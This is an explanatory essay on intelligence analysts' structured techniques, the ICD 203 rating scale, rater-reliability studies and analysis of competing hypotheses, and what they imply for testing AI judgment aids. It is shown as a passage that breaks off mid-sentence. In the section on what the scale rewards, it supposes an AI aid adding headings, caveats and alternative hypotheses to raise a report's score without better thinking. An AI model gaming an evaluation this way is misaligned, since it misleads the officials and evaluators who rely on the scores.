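# Structured judgment techniques from intelligence analysis and what they teach about building and testing AI judgment aids

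## Why analysts adopted structured techniques, and what they were meant to improve

Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. They range from listing assumptions to having two teams argue opposite cases. Much of the thinking behind them comes from the CIA of the late 1970s and 1980s, and American intelligence agencies now teach them widely. They are also relevant to the design of AI judgment aids, which are AI systems that advise, criticise, organise evidence or pool views to improve a person's or group's judgment. Later events often don't show clearly whether a judgment was right, a problem that intelligence analysts have faced for decades and that the builders of these systems face too.

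Intelligence analysts read material from spies, satellites, intercepts and newspapers, and write assessments for officials who have to make decisions. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes their main product as judgment that supports decisions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) divides the work into forming judgments, preparing forecasts and generating insights.

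In 2002, American analysts faced the question of what Saddam Hussein, the president of Iraq, intended. A forecaster could have asked whether Iraq would admit weapons inspectors by a certain date, and everybody would have known the answer once the date passed. But that answer would have left his intentions about as unclear as before. If he admitted the inspectors, he might have had nothing to hide, he might have hidden his weapons well, or he might have wanted to buy time.

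### Judgment beyond prediction

Judgment beyond prediction covers the parts of an analyst's work other than forecasting events. In *Risks and Riddles*, an article in Smithsonian magazine, Gregory Treverton used the Iraqi case to suggest that analysts had asked the wrong kind of question. Treverton is a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's joint intelligence estimates. The Iraqi case can illustrate all five parts of judgment beyond prediction.

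- Framing the question. Analysts can ask "Does Iraq have chemical weapons?" or they can ask "Whom does Saddam fear most, and what does he want them to believe?" The second question leads to different evidence.
- Finding explanations. An evasive leader may be hiding weapons. He may also be hiding the fact that he has none, because he wants his neighbours to stay afraid of him.
- Weighing evidence. Obstruction of inspectors fits both of those explanations, so it does little to separate them, however much of it there is.
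- Exposing assumptions. The presidential commission on the Iraqi weapons failure concluded that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", a finding that Treverton and C. Bryan Gabbard quote in *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), written for the research organisation RAND.
- Comparing options. An official choosing between longer inspections, tighter sanctions and war needs to know how each would play out if Saddam is armed, and how each would play out if he is bluffing.

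Treverton distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody on your side knows it yet. The number and range of Soviet missiles were puzzles that enough evidence would settle, which is why Washington spent billions on satellites. A mystery has no definitive answer, because the answer depends on how many factors, some of them unknown, will interact in the future. More information will not resolve it and may obscure the few facts that matter. An analyst can at most frame the mystery by identifying the critical factors and drawing on some sense of how they have interacted before.

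The same subject can move from one category to the other. Treverton treats the September 11 hijackers' plan as a mystery until they boarded the aircraft and as a puzzle afterwards, when investigators easily picked up their trail. Iraq's weapons looked like a perfect puzzle, and American intelligence treated them as one but got the answer wrong. Treverton suggests that treating them as a mystery might have shifted attention from technical details to Saddam's thinking.

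The line between puzzles and mysteries is not sharp. A leader's intentions are partly a fact about the present, which a well-placed source might report, and partly something he has not decided yet and will decide in response to what others do. Puzzles also require judgment beyond prediction. Somebody counting missiles from blurred photographs has to weigh evidence and notice assumptions too. The difference is that with a puzzle there is some hope of finding out later who was right.

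### How the techniques arose

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986. He had spent 24 years in the agency's operations directorate before moving to analysis in 1975. Jack Davis, who wrote the book's introduction, places him beside three better-known reformers, whose stories show what analysis lacked.

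Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who chaired the Board of National Estimates until 1967, wanted analysts to apply scientific method and avoid vague wording. He told them to "make the call", but said little about how to get round the limits of their own minds. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1982 to 1986, personally reviewed almost every in-depth paper before publication. He sent many back to the managers who had approved them, complaining that the judgments were poorly supported. Davis reports that standards rose quickly, but nobody had written down how to meet them, which led to a good deal of wasted effort. Douglas MacEachin, who held the same post from 1993 to 1996, read published papers at weekends. By his count, roughly a third had no discernible argument behind their judgments and another third had a flawed one. Although this was one senior reader's impression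 rather than a measurement, it led him to require analysts to spell out their "linchpins", the assumptions an argument depends on, and to put nearly all of them through a new course.

Heuer proposed a theory of why good analysts make mistakes. People make sense of a complicated world by building a simplified mental model, then interpret new information through it. They therefore tend to treat additional information as confirmation of the model when they should use it to test the model. Expertise does not prevent this. Heuer observes that the people who know most about a subject have the most to unlearn when it changes, and some specialists on Germany needed prodding from their generalist supervisors before they accepted that reunification was under way. Analysts are also prone to assume that foreign leaders reason as Americans would. And finding no evidence of deception proves little, since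 a competent deceiver would leave none.

Davis draws three claims from this work: the mind handles uncertainty badly, knowing about one's biases does little by itself to help, and tools that force an analyst to structure information, challenge assumptions and explore other interpretations can substantially improve the analysis. The best-known of these tools is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which tests each rival explanation against the available evidence. The first two claims rest on a large experimental literature in cognitive psychology, but evidence for them does not show that the tools in the third claim work.

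The intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction turned these ideas from a training subject into something close to official doctrine. Section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* is titled "Alternative analysis of intelligence by the intelligence community". Another section, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, provides for reviews of finished intelligence. Reviewers should check whether a product describes the reliability of its sources, expresses uncertainty properly, separates evidence from the analyst's assumptions and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) set out similar standards in 2007.

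Agencies then published handbooks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) described itself as a companion to a primer from the CIA's Sherman Kent School, so a version of the CIA text existed before the US government issued its March 2009 edition. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* opens with the "mind-set" challenge and presents the techniques as help with complex events, ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind, especially where adversaries conceal their intentions. It sorts them into diagnostic techniques for making assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques for challenging the current view, and imaginative techniques for looking for new perspectives and alternative outcomes.

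By then SATs were meant to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgment as well as reduce bias, as the National Academies noted in a 2011 study of intelligence analysis. A technique can achieve one of these aims without the others. It could fully document biased reasoning, or help a team reach a better answer without recording how. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, emphasises the record, arguing that even if gains in accuracy are modest, a structured assessment is easier to defend, and colleagues can review and revise it as events develop. That is a reasonable defence of a technique, but it differs from the claim that made the techniques attractive after Iraq, which was that they would help analysts avoid being wrong.

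### Face validity and tested validity

A technique has face validity when it looks as if it should work. Heuer and Randolph Pherson defended structured analytic techniques on this ground in their 2011 textbook, writing that a technique has face validity if it targets a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to deal with it. To establish tested validity, researchers have to choose an outcome in advance, give the technique to some analysts but not to comparable ones, and see whether the first group does better.

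American intelligence agencies invested heavily in structured analytic techniques (SATs). *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), found that the agencies strongly promoted SATs but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis. In interviews in 2014, managers, analysts and methodologists described no agency that routinely measured the use or effect of SATs. Heuer himself had pointed out in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the money to test them systematically.

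The few existing experiments were old and had mixed results. In Robert Folker's trials with military analysts, published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other. Artner and colleagues suggest that the agencies' continued spending on the techniques implies a generally good experience with them. That inference seems weak, since agencies also keep spending because a commission told them to improve, and a visible procedure is easy to show to a commission.

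Almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow for short deadlines, though advocates answer that using them early saves time later in editing and coordination. Other critics think the techniques displace expert intuition or cannot cope with fast-changing situations. There is also a risk that analysts will complete the procedures as routine paperwork, without the thinking they were meant to provoke.

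### What RAND found in 63 intelligence products

For their pilot review Artner and colleagues read 63 finished products in three batches and noted which showed signs of a SAT.

| Batch | Products | Showed a SAT | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, two-team debate, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
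| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

In total, 18 of the 63 papers used a structured technique, including two National Intelligence Council papers in which it appeared only in a box or an appendix. The CIA papers should have been likely to use SATs, since RAND picked long ones and the agency is known for emphasizing these techniques. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers because nearly all of them included a note on research methods. ACH appears in none of the 18, even though it is the most famous technique.

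The papers with SATs considered a wider range of outcomes and implications for the United States. On the ICD 203 standards, they were clearly better at offering alternatives and somewhat better at arguing logically and separating assumptions from judgments. The papers without SATs often showed deep expertise, but they tended to give a single outlook in which present trends continued. On other standards the two groups looked similar, and few papers in either group consistently described how reliable their sources were. Even the scenario papers often didn't explain where their scenarios came from, although transparency is supposed to be a main advantage of the method.

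None of this shows that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts or their managers decided which papers would use one, and they may have picked broad, long-range topics where analysts would consider several outcomes anyway, or given those papers more time and better people. The reviewers could see which papers used a SAT when they judged quality. The result is also partly circular, because ten of the 18 papers used scenarios, and a paper built on alternative scenarios will contain alternatives more or less by definition.

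The review did not score accuracy. Every paper that used a SAT dealt mainly with mysteries, so there was often no answer to score against. The sample therefore offers no evidence on how SATs perform on puzzles. Artner and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of method. They recommend larger reviews and controlled experiments with groups of analysts, and warn that even a large correlation between SAT use and quality ratings would not establish cause.

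### The case for AI that improves judgment

Some AI researchers want machines that help with this same kind of problem. Samuel Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, argue in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024) that AI has become smarter faster than it has become wise. By wisdom they mean strategies for problems that ordinary analysis cannot solve, including knowing the limits of one's knowledge and taking other people's perspectives. They think AI with better command of its own reasoning would be safer, easier to understand and better at cooperating. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, ran an essay competition in 2024 on automating wisdom and philosophy. Its rationale was that advanced AI will put people in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations, where good choices may depend on how far AI can supply good thinking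 as well as rapid change. Much like Heuer's third claim, both arguments offer a plausible remedy for a real weakness, but they don't show that any particular aid works.

Forecasting is in a much better position, and AI systems now compete with strong human forecasters. Progress is easier there because forecasts can be scored against outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. With scores averaged over a few hundred questions, you can rank people and AI systems on the same list, then change an AI system and see whether its rank improves.

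If an AI aid in 2002 had told an official that Saddam was probably bluffing to deter his neighbours, the discovery that Iraq had no stockpiles would have counted in its favour. But it would not have settled why he behaved as he did, because he could also have disarmed and failed to convince anyone. Calculating a Brier score requires a known outcome, $o$, so we could not use one to score the aid's claim about his motive.

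## Measuring judgment when no outcome will settle it

When researchers cannot wait for an outcome, they need another way to tell whether a technique or an AI aid has improved anyone's judgment. They have seven main measures, and each covers only part of the work.

| Yardstick | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a calculated answer in an invented case | Whether someone draws the right conclusion from the information given | Framing the question, finding information, doubting sources |
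| Coherence | Contradictions among a person's probabilities | Errors that fit together neatly |
| Recognising diagnostic evidence | Whether someone notices which facts separate the hypotheses | Whether they then combine those facts correctly |
| Rated quality of reasoning | How well a written argument supports its conclusion | False premises and errors that raters overlook |
| Experts' ratings of a decision | How sensibly someone compared the options | Mistakes that the experts share |
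| Number and range of hypotheses | How widely someone searched | Whether any of the hypotheses is plausible |
| Change in confidence | Whether a technique had an effect on people | Whether it moved them towards the truth |

### The yardsticks at work on a puzzle

In an invented case, researchers can supply all the relevant information and calculate the correct answer. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, used a case that takes place on a game show. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a flying licence. The host introduces someone drawn at random from all 200, who turns out to have no licence, and the problem is to work out how likely this person is to belong to group A. Eighty members of A and 40 members of B have no licence, so the answer is 80/120, or about 67%.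 Teams of volunteers had two days for this and other problems, and only 7% of their answers to this one were correct. The Zuma tribe task, an invented case from experiments on ACH, works in a similar way.

In one rationale, the writer gave 25% for group A and 75% for group B. These add up to 100%, so they would pass a coherence check, but the writer had calculated the odds for someone who *does* have a licence.

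Coherence checks are still worth running, because they work without knowing the correct answer and the errors they catch always reduce accuracy. Suppose an analyst gives 70% to one explanation and 50% to another, when exactly one of them must be true. Taking ten points off each gives 60% and 40%. The Brier scores for the original pair add up to 0.34 if the first explanation is true and 0.74 if the second is. The totals for the adjusted pair are 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower, and therefore better, in both cases.

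The puzzle also shows what makes evidence diagnostic. A member of group A is twice as likely to lack a licence as a member of group B (80% against 40%), so the missing licence favours A by two to one. Real cases rarely come with such figures. To judge how diagnostic Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors was, an analyst had to estimate how likely Saddam would have been to obstruct them if he had nothing to hide. That estimate depends on his motives, which were themselves in dispute.

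Researchers can easily measure a change in confidence, but the change alone doesn't show whether a judgment became more accurate. Suppose that in 2002 an AI aid had persuaded an official to lower the probability that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons from 90% to 60%. Iraq had none, so the official's Brier score would have improved from 0.81 to 0.36. If Iraq had had stockpiles, the same change would have worsened the score from 0.01 to 0.16.

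Counting hypotheses has a similar weakness, since anyone can pad a list with implausible ones. Experts can discard those and judge whether a recommended decision makes sense, but they may all share the same mistaken assumption. A panel of weapons specialists in 2002 might well have approved of a plan that assumed Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons.

Researchers can also test for particular biases. MITRE's *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* describes tests developed for a research programme called Sirius. Some questions, mostly multiple-choice, test whether people can recognise a bias, and separate tasks test whether they avoid it in their own judgments. Testing these separately is useful given Davis's point that knowing about biases does little by itself to help. However, someone who avoided every bias on the test could still be wrong about a real case, such as Saddam.

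### ICD 203 and its rating scale

Ratings of reasoning quality deserve the most attention here because people can apply them to almost any written assessment, including one about a mystery. American intelligence agencies already use such ratings under a directive called ICD 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, replaced the 2007 version with a fuller one in January 2015. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards* on the intelligence community's website.

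ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards for the written product:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods, including possible deception.
2. Express uncertainty and explain where it comes from.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong.
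4. Assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and name signs that would make them more or less likely.
5. Address the implications for the reader.
6. Argue clearly and logically, acknowledging significant contrary information.
7. Explain how the judgments differ from earlier ones.
8. Make accurate judgments, without avoiding difficult ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use charts, maps and other visual material where appropriate.

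The directive defines a set of likelihood terms for the second standard. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. It also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which concerns the basis for a judgment. An analyst may think a coup likely but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on one source. The directive forbids analysts to combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Readers could mistake "We have high confidence that a coup is likely" for one very strong prediction.

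The directive also requires every agency to evaluate its products against the standards. ODNI's evaluators use a rating scale that does not appear to be public. Van Gelder (2019), in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like*, considers the scale very well suited to its task in many ways but sees some serious problems with it. He belongs to SWARM, a University of Melbourne project on group reasoning funded by the US intelligence community's research agency.

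In a companion post, van Gelder describes how the scale works. The scale is 26 pages long, with about two pages for each tradecraft standard. Raters mark a product as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on every standard except accuracy, and add written comments. Two raters discuss the product and agree on an evaluation, which a third rater checks.

The levels of the accuracy standard, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", describe how the analyst stated a judgment. According to the directive, clear meaning allows readers to assess accuracy later, once they have the necessary information. So a report could earn full marks on the accuracy standard and turn out to be false.

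### How far raters agree

If two raters give the same report very different scores, the scores depend more on the rater than on the report. Before SWARM took up the question in 2017, nobody had published a study of the scale's inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different raters' scores for the same report agree.

In the fuller of its two studies, published in 2019, SWARM recruited 15 people who had experience of marking essays and who had or were working towards research degrees, mostly doctorates. They spent two hours practising on sample reports and settling differences over what the standards meant. Each then rated the same 64 reports over four days. Individuals and teams had written these reports about four invented intelligence problems. The raters used eight of the nine standards, because the invented problems had no earlier reports for analysts to be consistent with.

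The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent.

A single rater's scores had an ICC of 0.366, which is poor. Averaging several raters' scores raised it substantially, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Suppose each score is the report's quality, with variance $Q$ across reports, plus an error with variance $E$. A single rater's reliability is then $r = Q/(Q+E)$. When $k$ raters make independent errors, some score too high and others too low, so the error in their average has a variance of only $E/k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

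$$R_k = \frac{Q}{Q+E/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.366$ and three raters, this gives $1.098/1.732$, or about 0.63.

| Raters averaged | ICC in the study | Spearman-Brown prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

The researchers advised agencies to use at least three raters. Reliability with three raters was just high enough to count as "good", but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 0.80, so some trios may do no better than fair. Dropping the standard on visual material raised the ICC for three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have. The raters had considered that standard neither critical to good reasoning nor clear to apply.

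The formula cannot distinguish quality from a bias that all the raters share, because it treats everything their scores have in common as quality. If all 15 raters gave extra marks to long reports, their scores would agree more and the ICC would rise. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of any one rater's quirks but not of this shared bias.

Training raters is the other obvious remedy. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018), an earlier SWARM study, reports two experiments with postgraduate students in London. In the first, students rated reports after only reading the scale. With three students per report, the ICC was 0.294, and their scores correlated only weakly (0.29) with ratings from SWARM members who knew the problems well. In the second, different students first spent 45 minutes agreeing on the rating of a practice report. The ICC rose to 0.612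 and the correlation with the SWARM members' ratings to 0.61.

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The second experiment had only ten reports with three raters, and the confidence interval for its ICC ran from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also picked the reports on which the first group agreed least. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would tend to rise with new raters even if the training did nothing. The students also still disagreed substantially about how well the reports described their sources and how logical their arguments were.

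Marcoci and colleagues also found that reliability depends on how the marks are combined. The reliability of 0.294 came from adding them up. Under an alternative system, which sets a minimum mark on every standard for each overall grade, the untrained students' reliability fell to zero. One low mark can lower the overall grade under such a system, so a disagreement about a single standard matters much more.

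### What the scale rewards

Even perfect agreement would not show that the scale measures good reasoning. After the 2019 study, SWARM held a discussion with the 15 raters, and several complained of box-ticking. One said the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that scored highly for its clear message although it didn't answer the question. An analyst who tried to explain a probability and got it wrong could also score lower than one who gave no explanation.

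Van Gelder thinks tired or bored raters are especially likely to check only whether a report looks as if it meets a standard. To judge whether a report properly separates assumptions from evidence, a rater has to work out what it assumes, which can be hard. Looking for a paragraph headed "Assumptions" is much easier. An AI aid could add such a paragraph to any report, along with some caveats and a few alternative hypotheses, and this might raise the score without improving the thinking.

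He also objects to how the standards divide the subject. Some cover several things at once. For example, one standard covers both sources and methods, but an analyst may describe sources carefully and say nothing about methods. Other standards overlap. Logical argument and considering alternatives are separate standards, but much intelligence work is inference to the best explanation, so an analyst can hardly argue logically without considering alternatives.

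Adding up the marks also treats every standard as equally important. The eight standards with numerical marks give a maximum of 24 points. A report that scores 0 for logic and 3 for everything else gets 21, the same as an otherwise flawless report with no charts. Multiplying the marks would reduce the illogical report to zero, but also the one without charts. Weights could reflect the importance of each standard, but somebody would have to choose them, and the right weights probably vary with the kind of report. Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI calculates totals, though he expects managers will want a single number.

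The scale also takes a lot of work to use. To check that a report covers the important alternatives, a rater has to think of them first, which can be as hard as writing the report. Novices may need more guidance than 26 pages can offer. Experts often see at once where an argument fails, but they still have to go through every standard.

Van Gelder's colleague Ashley Barnett proposed the reverse approach, in which a report starts with full marks and loses them for specific problems the rater finds. SWARM calls this a "negative" method. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a version called the Reasoning Stress Test. It treats an analysis as well reasoned if the arguments establish the stated conclusion, which is a more specific test than nine standards of varying importance. This would penalize the report that has excellent headings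 and broken logic. However, the method depends heavily on the rater, because a report loses no marks for a flaw the rater misses. The hardest flaw to notice is the omission of a good explanation that neither the writer nor the rater thought of.

The scale's critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than its defenders make. In *Benchmarking Best Practices*, written for the National Intelligence University, Bishop (2024) says champions and many critics agree that the standards are better than what came before. They are necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, and raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". Raising the floor seems a reasonable aim, given how many CIA papers MacEachin thought had no argument at all. Requiring every paper to state an argument, its assumptions and some alternatives could help with papers like those, even if it does little for the best analysts.

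The evidence that the worst reports are now better reasoned is weak. Bishop reports steady improvement in scores, but the evaluators apply the same standards that agencies teach their analysts, so rising scores show that analysts have learned to meet those standards. To show that the reasoning in the worst reports has improved, someone would need to compare old and new reports by another method, preferably with raters who do not know which are which.

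### Choosing the better of two arguments

In one such method, forced choice, raters see two arguments about the same problem and pick the one that justifies its answer better. They don't have to decide what "good" means on a four-point scale or how much a missing chart matters.

The game-show puzzle comes from a test of this method. Marcoci and colleagues collected 279 written arguments from teams of five to 21 people who had worked on problems with known answers, including logic questions, syllogisms, estimates and photographs to locate. Raters compared the arguments in pairs without being told which answers were right. When one answer was more accurate, 218 novices recruited online picked the argument for it 62.2% of the time, and six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning picked it 74.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

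The experts had an easier set of problems, because the researchers gave them nine that suited their expertise. In a later analysis of arguments that both groups had rated, the figures were 76% for experts and 66% for novices. Both groups worked fast, with a median time per choice of about nine seconds for novices and about 14 for experts, though they had usually read the arguments before.

Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of work, since 100 arguments make 4,950 pairs. But if A beats B and B beats C, a researcher can assume that A beats C, and the experts' choices followed this pattern in 90% of cases. With a sorting method that uses this assumption, three raters could rank 100 arguments in about 2,000 judgments altogether. Forced choice yields only a ranking, so it could show that analysts argue better with an AI aid than without one, but not that either group's arguments are good enough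 for an official to rely on.

Would a vote among experts do better than one expert? If each of three experts picks the better answer with probability 0.744 and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.744^3 + 3(0.744^2)(0.256) \approx 0.84$$

The first term covers the cases when all three are right, and the second covers those when exactly two are. But two independent experts with this accuracy would agree only about 62% of the time, either because both were right ($0.744^2 \approx 0.55$) or because both were wrong ($0.256^2 \approx 0.07$). The real experts agreed 81% of the time, though the comparison is rough because that figure includes pairs of equally accurate answers. If the 81% rate also held for the other pairs, both experts would be wrong about 16% of the time, more than twice as often as if they were independent. A third expert would then often make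 the same mistake, so a vote would probably gain much less than the calculation suggests.

The experts have similar training and read the same texts, so an error one overlooks is likely to get past the others. On the game-show puzzle they did worse than guessing, picking the more accurate answer only 44% of the time. When individual accuracy is below 50%, majority voting lowers it further. Three independent experts who are each right 44% of the time would reach the right majority only 41% of the time.

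### Does better reasoning lead to truer conclusions?

Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind ICD 203: that evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. In their 2018 experiments, they addressed the first two and deferred the third. The forced-choice results give the third some support. The share of comparisons an argument won correlated with the accuracy of its answer at 0.41 for expert raters and 0.34 for novices. The argument's length, which a computer can count, correlated with accuracy at 0.27.

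So, at least on these problems, better arguments tended to reach more accurate conclusions. But with a correlation of 0.41, argument quality accounts for only about 17% of the variation in accuracy. A team can argue well from false premises, or guess correctly and explain its answer badly.

The larger doubt is whether the result carries over to real intelligence questions. Almost all of the problems had answers that a rater could work out or check. An expert comparing two arguments about a syllogism can solve the syllogism and choose the argument that reaches the right conclusion, without judging the quality of the reasoning. Nobody can do that with assessments of why Saddam obstructed the inspectors.

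The differences between problems fit this suspicion. Novices picked the better answer 98% of the time on a visual pattern puzzle, but only 52% of the time when predicting the next move in a game of checkers and 51% when estimating the number of sweets in a jar, hardly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the experts did badly on the game-show puzzle partly because so few teams had solved it. But when teams had to identify the source of a document, only 17% of answers were correct, and novices still picked the better one 74% of the time. A proposed source is fairly easy to check, whereas a wrong probability calculation can look as competent as a right one. This comparison rests on a handful of problems, so it is suggestive at best.

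When raters cannot check the answer, they have to judge the argument, and they may reward fluent prose. Of the 14 raters in the 2019 ICD 203 study who answered a question about this, eight thought the scale "fairly useful" for telling good reasoning from good writing, and the other six thought it less useful. The forced-choice study does not show that style misled its raters, and their choices were a better guide to accuracy than length was. But Marcoci and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict the raters' preferences from features of the text, such as words that compare things or elaborate on a point. It worked well on new arguments about familiar problems. On unfamiliar problems, its predictions were at best about as good a guide to accuracy as word count. Features that go with good reasoning about one problem may therefore be a poor guide to it on another, which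 is also a reason for caution about using AI models as raters.

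## Weighing evidence against rival hypotheses

When analysts lack figures like those in the game-show puzzle, they can use ACH to find the facts that separate one explanation from its rivals. ACH is one of the few structured techniques that researchers have tested in controlled experiments.

Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to change how analysts usually work. In the book chapter that introduces the technique, he writes that they pick the answer that seems most likely, look through the information for support, and stop if they find enough. Comparing all the hypotheses at once would show them how much of that information also supports other answers. Few people can keep five hypotheses in their heads and remember how every report bears on each, so Heuer had analysts write it all down in a table.

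### The eight steps

The list below applies Heuer's steps to the question of why Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors.

1. List the hypotheses. A group of analysts with different backgrounds brainstorms and puts off judging the ideas until everyone has finished. Saddam may be hiding weapons, he may be bluffing to frighten his neighbours, or he may have disarmed and resent the inspections. Analysts should keep an idea that merely lacks support, and drop it only when they have evidence against it. More than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable.
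2. List the evidence and arguments. These include the analysts' own assumptions, and anything they would expect to see but don't. If Saddam has stockpiles, somebody should be guarding and maintaining them.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. Obstruction fits all three, so it has no diagnostic value.
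4. Refine the matrix. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that doesn't separate them to another list.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the likeliest.
6. Look again at the few items that drive the conclusion. Would it survive if one of them were wrong, or if Iraq had planted it?
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
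8. Name future events that would suggest the analysis is going wrong.

Heuer considered the third step perhaps the most important and the easiest to misunderstand, because people naturally take one hypothesis at a time and look for evidence that supports it. Analysts who work across the rows, comparing each item of evidence against every hypothesis, often discover that their view depends on two or three items and that the rest are consistent with all the hypotheses.

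### Why only the minuses count

In the versions that agencies now teach, analysts score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so the method favors B, even though four of the five items are highly consistent with A and only one is consistent with B.

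Heuer wanted analysts to count the evidence against each hypothesis because it is more informative than the evidence for it. Anyone can list many facts consistent with a reasonable hypothesis, but facts that clearly contradict one are rare. People also give too much weight to support for what they already believe, and counting the evidence against a hypothesis helps counteract that bias. He presented the rule as borrowed from science, where researchers try to refute hypotheses and accept the survivors only tentatively.

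Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can falsify theories but never prove them. Popper had universal claims in mind. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is a claim about a particular case, and a single report will rarely disprove it. If contrary evidence only makes a hypothesis less likely, there is no good reason to ignore evidence that makes it more likely.

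Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the five possible ratings, from −2 to 2, mean that the evidence had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of turning up if the hypothesis were true. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is

$$0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 0.066 \text{ under A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5^3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \approx 0.026 \text{ under B.}$$

The evidence then favours A by about two and a half to one, so counting the minuses leads to the wrong hypothesis. But if −2 means a 1% chance, the figure for A falls to 0.0066 and B is four times as well supported. Heuer's rule works when the contrary evidence is close to conclusive, but a −2 looks the same in the matrix whether the chance was 10% or 1%.

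Heuer was more cautious about the tally than some of his followers. He called it a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggested filling each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. This comes close to a proper calculation, but analysts would still have to multiply the probabilities down each column and account for how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

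### The Zuma tribe task

Mandel and colleagues invented a case that allows that calculation. A detainee has been drawn at random from a region called Zuma, where four tribes live. The Acanda (5% of the population) and Conda (30%) are hostile, while the Bango (20%) and Dengo (45%) are friendly. Analysts learn twelve facts about the detainee, such as age, language and religion, and how common each feature is in each tribe. A truth serum guarantees that the detainee's answers are honest.

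The detainee speaks Zimban. So do 75% of the Acanda, but the tribe is so small that only about 9% of Zimban speakers belong to it. Out of every 2,000 inhabitants of Zuma, 850 speak Zimban: 75 Acanda, 100 Bango, 450 Conda and 225 Dengo. The tribes' shares of the population are called base rates, and judging only by how well a description fits is called base-rate neglect. Under ACH, an analyst must decide whether speaking Zimban is "consistent" with being Acanda, but the instructions don't define the word. One analyst might be thinking of the 75%, another of the 9%, and a third might simply feel that the detainee sounds like an Acanda.

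Bayes' rule combines all twelve facts with the base rates. For each tribe, multiply its base rate by the probability of every feature in that tribe, then divide by the total for all four tribes:

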